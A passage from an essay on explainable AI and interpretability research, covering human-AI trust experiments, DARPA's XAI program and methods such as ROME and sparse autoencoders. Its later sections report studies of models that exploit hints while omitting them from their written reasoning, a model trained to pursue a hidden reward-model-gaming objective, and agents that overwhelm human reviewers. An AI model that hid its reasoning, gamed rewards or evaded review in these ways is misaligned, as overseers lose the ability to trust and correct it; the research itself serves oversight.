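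Her argument is therefore strongest for decisions such as bail and credit, where the data are a table of meaningful facts. There, a developer should have to show that a readable model does worse before using a black box. The argument is weakest for DARPA's analyst, whose data are mostly video and images. The analyst would still need a deep network to find the trucks, and a way to check any explanation of what the network found.

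## Whether explanations lead people to trust AI at the right times

Measuring appropriate trust, the XAI program's goal for its users, requires knowing both the share of the system's right answers that a user accepts and the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance and rejecting right ones underreliance. An explanation clearly helps if it reduces one without increasing the other. If it leads the user to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, she trusts the system more but may be no better at knowing when to trust it. A questionnaire about how much she trusts the system cannot distinguish these outcomes.

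### How trust can rise without better decisions

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. The user ends up with the correct answer if she accepts a right answer or overrides a wrong one, so their joint accuracy is

a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, an analyst might accept 72 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She gets 82 cases right (72 right answers accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected), slightly more than the system alone. Explanations then lead her to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones. She now agrees with the system in 90 cases instead of 82, so her measured trust has gone up, but she still gets 82 cases right (76 right answers accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected).

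If r and w instead rise by the same number of percentage points, the user gets more cases right, because the system gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A user who accepts 60% of both gets 48 + 8 = 56 of 100 cases right. If explanations persuade her to accept 90% of both, she gets 72 + 2 = 74. She gets 18 more cases right without becoming any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the system alone would have got 80.

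### Teams that do worse than their AI

Many experiments that seemed to show that explanations help had this second pattern. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In the studies they tabulated, the AI alone would have done even better. The table gives four of these studies.

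| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| Predicting house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

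The house-price figures come from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018), which gave people regression models, some simple enough to read in full. People were better at predicting a model's output when the model used few features, but seeing how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. A model that people can read in full is a faithful explanation of itself, so these results suggest that faithfulness alone does not produce appropriate trust.

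Bansal and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so each had a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, most explanations were words that LIME highlighted. For the logic questions, the researchers adapted short written arguments from a test-preparation book.

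On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw words supporting the answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out.

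Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone could judge those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that obvious mistakes may have led participants to rely on the AI less.

One improved version of the explanations highlighted passages that a researcher had picked by hand, and showed evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. For beer reviews, 70% of participants with this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

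*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) opens by quoting the XAI program's goal and reports a similar test, which two researchers at the US Army's research laboratory worked on. In the test, 300 people made 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, using the COMPAS data, and half predicted whether a person had a high income. Within each half, 50 people had no AI help, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an if-then rule explaining it.

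The AI improved people's income predictions, but the explanations made no significant difference on either task. People followed the AI somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong, whether or not they saw explanations. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 saw no explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues pointed out that without the group that saw only predictions, they could easily have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

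Researchers can also show a control group fake explanations. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations from pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. People who saw real SHAP scores chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people who saw random numbers in the same kind of bar chart. The group shown random numbers may have picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. If so, comparing SHAP's 61.6% with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate the benefit of its explanations.

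### How large the average effect is

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. In the studies that compared AI with and without explanations, which had 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If accuracy in an experiment has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 points. The studies with the lowest risk of bias showed a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero, while those with the highest risk showed a gain of 0.28. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

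An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 per group and Bansal and colleagues about 100, so they cannot rule out a small benefit. But a large and general benefit, which DARPA expected in 2016 for its analysts, would very likely have shown up in Haag's average.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. A person working with a more accurate AI can improve on it only by choosing well which of its answers to override, and the experiments above suggest that explanations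 rarely help people do that.

Explanations affect people's feelings more consistently than their decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a system better, but tests of their actual understanding and measures of trust gave mixed results.

### Mushrooms and nearest neighbors

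Explanations did help people decide which wild mushrooms to pick. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes experiments in Austria with a fictitious phone app called Forestly. Participants looked at a photograph of a mushroom and the app's predictions of its species, then decided whether it was edible and whether they would pick it. The researchers used species with dangerous or harmless lookalikes and included cases where the AI was wrong.

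In the first experiment, with 410 people online, some participants also saw a Grad-CAM map and the most similar photographs from the AI's data (its "nearest neighbors"). They made significantly more correct decisions than people without explanations. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The team repeated the comparison with 328 visitors to an arts festival, who searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms, and again found a benefit from explanations.

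Neither experiment showed which of the two explanations had helped. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) therefore divided 501 people into four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw Grad-CAM maps, one saw nearest neighbors, and one saw concepts found by a method based on Network Dissection. Nearest neighbors improved decisions the most. Humer and colleagues concluded that established methods such as Grad-CAM might be less useful to ordinary users than people expected.

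Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones and ones that raised concerns. A Grad-CAM map might raise concerns by highlighting only the background, for example. Explanations seemed to help most when they reassured people about a right answer or gave them a reason to doubt a wrong one. Appropriate trust requires this, but the benefit therefore depends on how often the method produces such explanations. The researchers deliberately included both reassuring and concerning explanations, so the benefit might be larger or smaller for mushrooms that people find in a forest.

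Nearest neighbors also suit this task unusually well. If the app identifies a mushroom as a parasol mushroom but the neighbors have a different stem, a person can see the mismatch without knowing anything about the network. A Grad-CAM map over the cap shows that the network used the cap, but the person would still need to know what a parasol mushroom's cap looks like.

### Why people accept wrong answers

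People over-rely on AI partly because they do not read explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction.

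This probably exaggerates how careless people were. The hidden instruction came with the easiest question, which all of these participants had already answered correctly, and the AI agreed with them. But all 283 participants in the analysis, taken together, spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, about the same as the AI's 73%. Final choices made in under two seconds were right more often than those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on difficult cases.

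Skimming may therefore be a sensible way to spend one's time. Checking an answer is worthwhile only if

q · d · L > c

where q is the probability that the AI is wrong, d is the probability that the check reveals the error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct answer, and the AI was wrong 16% of the time. Even a perfect check would earn a participant only 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 cents more per review on average, the equivalent of less than two seconds' pay. The researchers knew that participants might simply follow the AI, so they added bonuses for scoring above 90% and 95%, which nobody could earn by always agreeing with an AI that was right 84% of the time.

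An explanation can increase c if reading it takes longer than doing the task. In the student experiment, people took about four times as long to make their final choice with a written explanation as without one. For an analyst, looking at a photograph of a truck is usually quicker than working out whether a saliency map makes sense.

People also treat some explanations as signs of competence, regardless of their content. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed participants three robots that took identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in words, one only stated its actions, and one displayed the numbers that determined its actions. People with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with a background were more prone to do so. The study measured impressions, not decisions, but its results give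 little reason to think that technical training protects people from overreliance.

Language models make this problem harder because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both give readers something to check, although a source helps only readers who open it or already know whether to trust it.

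In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct AI advice led participants to learn faulty reasoning and do worse at the task after the AI's help ended. Measuring accuracy only while people worked with the AI would miss this harm.

### Overseeing agents

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running programs, and may ask its user to approve some of them. If 1% of these requests are harmful, the user will seldom find a problem by checking them, but approving a single harmful one may do serious damage.

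Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents are badly designed for human oversight. Users face so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention, and agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can properly review them. They cite research that found experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A plan is a kind of explanation, so a user who reads the plan without checking the agent's actions can approve something they would have rejected if they had checked.

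Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people lose the skills they need for oversight when they stop doing the work themselves. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate overseers and help them keep their skills.

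Their position paper reports no experiment, and some of the studies it relies on concern older kinds of automation. The argument about volume is convincing even so, because explaining every step gives the user even more to read. It is less certain that pauses would help, since people might click through them as they click through approval requests.

### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation, argued that AI recommendations take control away from the person making the decision. He also argued that they do not fit how people decide, which is by considering several possibilities and weighing the evidence for each. He proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person chooses which hypotheses to explore and the system provides evidence for and against each one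 without recommending an answer.

An ordinary system would label the loading-dock photograph "truck, 0.92" and then give reasons for that answer. With evaluative AI, the analyst might ask about two possibilities, a truck and a parked container. The system could show her the wheels as evidence for a truck and the lack of a visible cab as evidence against one. Blind agreement would be harder because the system wouldn't give her an answer to accept.

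Some evidence supports parts of this proposal. Bansal and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow an uncertain AI when they saw evidence for two answers instead of one. But this did not significantly improve their accuracy, because doubting an answer only helps if one can find a better one. The experiment only partly tested Miller's idea, since the AI still recommended an answer. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment on designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

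Miller's approach would take up an analyst's time, so it makes most sense for a few important decisions, such as whether to endorse a recommendation, and much less for sorting hundreds of clips. It also still requires faithful explanations, because a system that selects which evidence to show can mislead her by leaving something out.

### Making answers easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) proposed a simpler test in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argued that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In the inequality above, a useful explanation lowers c or raises d.

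*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested how effort affects people's reliance on AI in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, a person can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

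The mushroom experiments fit this account because people could compare the photographs themselves. The exception in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fits too, since explanations of wrong answers helped with book reviews that most people could judge correctly. In both cases, people could check the answer against something they could see or already understood. The account also explains why a faithful explanation may not help. A saliency map might correctly show that a classifier relied on the loading dock, but the analyst would still have to look for a truck.

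An explanation could save her far more work if the system searched ten hours of video and showed her exactly when and where in the frame the truck appeared. She could check that in seconds, even if she learned nothing about how the network recognized it. But this would only help her catch false alarms. If the system missed a truck, she would have to watch the video herself to find it.

For some decisions, people cannot check the AI's prediction at the time. Nobody can verify from a defendant's record whether he will be arrested again within two years, which may be one reason explanations did not help with the COMPAS predictions. DARPA's test operator has a similar problem, because she can check what a system did in a simulation but must still judge whether it will behave the same way in the field.

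## From explanations for users to the study of model internals

DARPA's test operator has to judge how a system will behave in untested conditions. Knowing what computation produces the system's behavior may help her more than another account of its past decisions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal features and computations that cause a network's behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms.

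A unit may respond reliably to wheels without affecting the classifier's decision about whether a picture shows a truck. To test whether the unit has a causal role, researchers have to change it and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

| | XAI program | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Analysts and operators with no expertise in machine learning | Mostly researchers and developers |
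| Object | Mostly a system's decisions | Units, features and connections inside a network |
| Evidence | How well users understand, trust and work with the system | What happens to the output when researchers change the internals |
| Purpose | Appropriate trust and effective use | Understanding the model, and finding and fixing hidden faults |

Explanations for users and the study of model internals overlap in places. Carnegie Mellon's backdoor tool served people who inspect models for hidden faults. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a similar hope that mechanistic interpretability researchers will find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them.

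### The line from the XAI program

Network Dissection, which labels a network's units with concepts that people have marked in images, came out just before the XAI program's work began, though it looks like a product of the program. David Bau, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues acknowledged the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department faculty fellowship, Toyota, Google and Amazon, among others, but not the XAI program.

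The program did pay for some of Bau's later work. Bau, Zhu and colleagues thanked the XAI program in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) and gave the number of Raytheon BBN's contract. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), by Bau and four others, cites the same contract in its acknowledgments.

Raytheon BBN's team started with explanations in the form of saliency maps, sentences and lists of features. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, the team's retrospective by Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, reported that showing people static explanations had only limited benefits. In one test, the team gave some people a general description of a system that answers questions about images, telling them, for instance, that it was almost always right when the answer was a sport or an animal and almost always wrong when it had to read letters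 or numbers. When predicting whether the system would succeed, people who saw the description were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people who did not.

The team then looked for ways to let people change a system as well as read about it. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* describes how a user can alter a rule inside an image generator so that, for example, trees grow from the tops of all the towers it draws. It ends by suggesting that people will want to edit language models such as GPT-3 in the same way.

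In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited factual associations in two smaller language models, using a formula they credited to the rewriting paper. They acknowledged support from the XAI program, another DARPA program called SAIL-ON, and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. The contract, the researcher and the mathematics all carried over from the earlier work, which makes this a well-documented link between the XAI program and mechanistic interpretability. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) also built on the rewriting method, to make an image classifier treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones.

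Bau later moved to Northeastern University. He and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which lists the field's unsolved problems. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, who was on Raytheon BBN's XAI team, later worked with Bau on NNsight, a software library for inspecting and altering the internals of language models.

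The acknowledgments show who paid for the work, but not whether it would have happened anyway. Bau was studying individual units before the program started, and he might have continued with other funding.

### Circuits

Chris Olah's research began separately from the XAI program, at technology companies. He and colleagues at Google published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018. Bau and colleagues, an XAI-funded team, cited it in 2020 as one of several works that had found units matching human concepts. The citation is not evidence that the program influenced Olah.

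In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed studying networks as features joined into circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. One of their examples was a car detector in an image classifier. Its weights were positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part, so it responded most strongly to windows above wheels.

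A saliency map might highlight the wheels, but the weights in a circuit show how the network combines wheels with windows. UCLA's And-Or graphs also described objects by their parts, but the researchers chose that structure for their system, whereas Olah's team looked for structure that the network had learned on its own.

The team found that the network had spread its car feature across several units in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Anyone who labeled those units "dog" would have missed their role in recognizing cars. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where his team continued to work on this problem.

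### Switching units off

Bau and colleagues tested whether labeled units affected a network's answers. They studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, concentrating on the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, they did the following:

1. Measure how well the network tells that scene from all others.
2. Force one unit to output zero, leave everything else unchanged, and measure again.
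3. Repeat this for every unit and rank the units by how much accuracy falls.
4. Switch off the most important units together and test the network on new pictures.

The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching them off reduced the network's accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20 units, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all scenes barely changed. When the team switched off the other 492 units instead, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

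This is much stronger evidence than a label or a saliency map, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 units most important to a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. However, forcing hundreds of units to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, much as a photograph with gray patches is unlike an ordinary photograph.

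The team also examined images that an attacker had altered imperceptibly to fool the classifier. One alteration made the classifier label a ski resort as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and the units for beds, heads and sofas responded more, which showed what the attack had changed. In a similar attack, described earlier, Grad-CAM's map for a dog still covered the dog, so a person looking only at that map would have seen nothing wrong.

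Editing a model by switching off single units has limits too. An image generator sometimes put watermarks on its pictures of churches, and researchers on the rewriting project tried to remove them. In 1,000 images, people could see 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely associated with text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units still left four at the bottom and began to distort the rest of the picture. Editing the layer's weights in a single direction, which combined many units, removed all the watermarks.

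### Tracing a fact through a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the state of token i after layer l. The attention term a brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

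Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of these states matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
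3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved state back in its place, then let the model continue.

If P is the probability of "Seattle", then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring one state raises it to 0.55. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.45, so restoring that state alone recovers more than half of the probability lost to the noise.

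The average total effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. The MLPs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the sentence. They also found causal tracing more informative than gradient-based saliency methods such as Integrated Gradients.

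### Editing the fact

To test this account, the team changed facts directly in the weights with a method called ROME. It treats part of an MLP as a memory, in which a matrix W turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it. To store a new value v* for a key k*, ROME changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarizes which keys the layer usually receives, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v*, the value the researchers want, and the value W currently gives for k*. This formula makes Ŵk* equal v* while disturbing other memories as little as possible.

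For example, suppose each key has two numbers and W returns every key unchanged. The researchers want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the update is the outer product of (−1, 1), the difference between the desired and current outputs, and the key (1, 0). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It returns (0, 1) for the edited key, and its output for the key (0, 1) is unchanged. But an edit can also affect related subjects, because their keys may overlap with the edited one. The key (1, 1), which overlaps with (1, 0), used to return (1, 1) and now returns (0, 2).

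Meng and colleagues tested their edits to GPT-2 XL on thousands of false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether the correct answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

| | New answer preferred | Also with other wording | Similar subjects still right |
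|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, made the model less accurate about similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided this, but its edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in a new city does not change its answer when someone asks for that city's most famous landmark.

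The edits worked best at about the same places that tracing had identified, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that the facts were stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) challenged this conclusion, finding that tracing results for individual facts did not help predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit may override a fact that the model stores somewhere else. ROME is therefore good evidence that researchers can control a fact by editing a particular layer, but weaker evidence that the model stores the fact there.

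### Features and sparse autoencoders

With both the watermarks and the car feature, the network seemed to represent a concept as a combination of units, and one unit may contribute to several concepts. Researchers call this superposition and think it lets a network represent more features than it has units, since only a few features matter for any one input.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these features. Teams including Anthropic's applied it to language models in 2023. It works as follows:

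1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer.
2. Use an encoder to turn each x into a longer list of feature activations, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ).
3. Use a decoder to rebuild the original activations, x̂ = W_d f + b_d.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to make the loss as small as possible.

The loss has two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The sum penalizes feature activations, so most of them are zero for any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers also have to limit the size of the decoder's columns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns.

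For example, a layer with two units might have activations x = (3, 4), and the decoder might have the three feature directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting the first feature to 5 and the others to zero rebuilds x exactly, as does setting the features to 0, 3 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.5 and 0.7, so minimizing the loss favors the description with one active feature.

The penalty also makes active features slightly weaker than the values that rebuild x. Lowering the first feature from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. A larger λ weakens features further, while a smaller λ lets more features become active and makes each one harder to interpret.

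Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats single neurons, directions in a layer and sparse autoencoder features alike, as units with one activation value per input. A feature's label can therefore be wrong in the same ways as a Network Dissection label. It may fit the strongest examples but miss the other inputs the feature responds to.

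Researchers can test a label by raising or lowering the feature inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. Even if it does, the autoencoder may have missed other features or split one concept into several, because it is trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

### When a simple probe does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these features were useful in practice. One task was to detect harmful intent in what users write to a language model. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations x and calculates

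p = σ(w·x + b)

where σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. The probe does not need a sparse autoencoder or any account of what the layer represents.

The sparse autoencoders did worse than this simple baseline, and in March 2025 the team announced that it would give them lower priority. DARPA's evaluators had also included a baseline for comparison, a control system without explanations.

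Other results resemble the false stories about Atari agents. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. The paper also cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the team found a group of components involved in one task, but they performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

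An intervention shows what a component does on the inputs tested, so it would not have prevented either problem by itself. Researchers still have to choose inputs varied enough to expose a mistaken label.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought seems to offer what DARPA wanted, a rationale in plain English, without any work on the model's internals. It also resembles the written justifications that Petsiuk and colleagues called "third-person", although it comes from the model itself, which uses it as input when producing the answer. Even so, it may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

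Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

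The team also trained a model in environments that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the environments its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reasoning usually argued for the wrong answer without revealing that the model had chosen it because of the hint.

These experiments resemble the ones with hospital tags on X-rays, because the researchers planted a cue and checked whether an explanation revealed it. But the hints were easy enough to use that a model could follow one without writing anything down, whereas a task with many steps may force it to write out its plans. Chains of thought may therefore be more informative about complicated misbehavior than about a simple shortcut.

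This protection could weaken as models improve, since a more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Methods that examine a model's internals become more valuable if its written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The best evidence that such methods can help with alignment comes from a contest at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The contest's model learned from made-up documents that reward models give higher scores to answers with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it learned to add those features even when they made its answers worse.

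Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing the objective. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

Sparse autoencoders can help an auditor who does not know what is hidden in a model, a use that DeepMind's comparison did not cover. She cannot train a linear probe, because that requires labeled examples of what it should detect, but she can browse a list of features for something suspicious. Like linear probes, the explanations in Adebayo and colleagues' user study were no help to people who did not know which cues to look for.

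But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and the unsuccessful team had neither, so the contest cannot show how much the internals contributed. The teams also knew that the model had a hidden objective, which researchers had planted. An objective that emerged during ordinary training might be harder to recognize, and an auditor would not know whether there was one to find.

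### Urgency and its critics

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that understanding how AI works was urgent. He wrote that people should not have to deploy very powerful AI without that understanding, because a model that had learned to deceive might behave well in every test. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also argued that opacity keeps AI out of decisions that must by law be explainable, and stops scientists from learning from a model's predictions about DNA and proteins. Rudin would address the legal problem by using a readable model.

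Hendrycks and Hiscott replied a month later that the approach rests on a mistake. They argue that a large network is a complex system like the weather, and meteorologists do not forecast storms by following every molecule. Their strongest argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If it still captured the model's behavior, nobody would need such a large model. The explanation would therefore leave things out, including the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

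This is a convincing argument against a complete explanation. But like Rudin's argument about faithful explanations, it does not rule out partial explanations that are true, such as that the network can barely recognize ski resorts without 20 of its units.

They also argue from the field's track record, and conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They do not mention DARPA or the XAI program, but they list saliency maps among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. Many such maps, including RISE's, do not describe a network's internal mechanism, so the list combines two research traditions. It also omits the auditing contest, which was published two months earlier.

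Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. They describe it as their own line of work, so they are not neutral. Like the circuits approach, representation engineering studies and alters a network's internals. The main difference is that it does not try to trace each step of the computation.

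### Tests of usefulness

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, wanted the field to judge its methods as an engineer would. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), he argued that researchers too often produced appealing interpretations without checking whether they were useful. He called for benchmarks based on practical tasks, such as finding a fault planted in a model. He and his colleagues built one by planting backdoors in image classifiers and testing 16 attribution methods. The methods often failed to point to the trigger in images that contained it.

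Such a benchmark has a known right answer, which most studies of model internals lack. As in the auditing contest, however, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, if a method cannot find a planted fault, there is little reason to trust it to find natural ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, came to a similar view after years of more ambitious work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, or tests it can run on today's models. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only if those fail.

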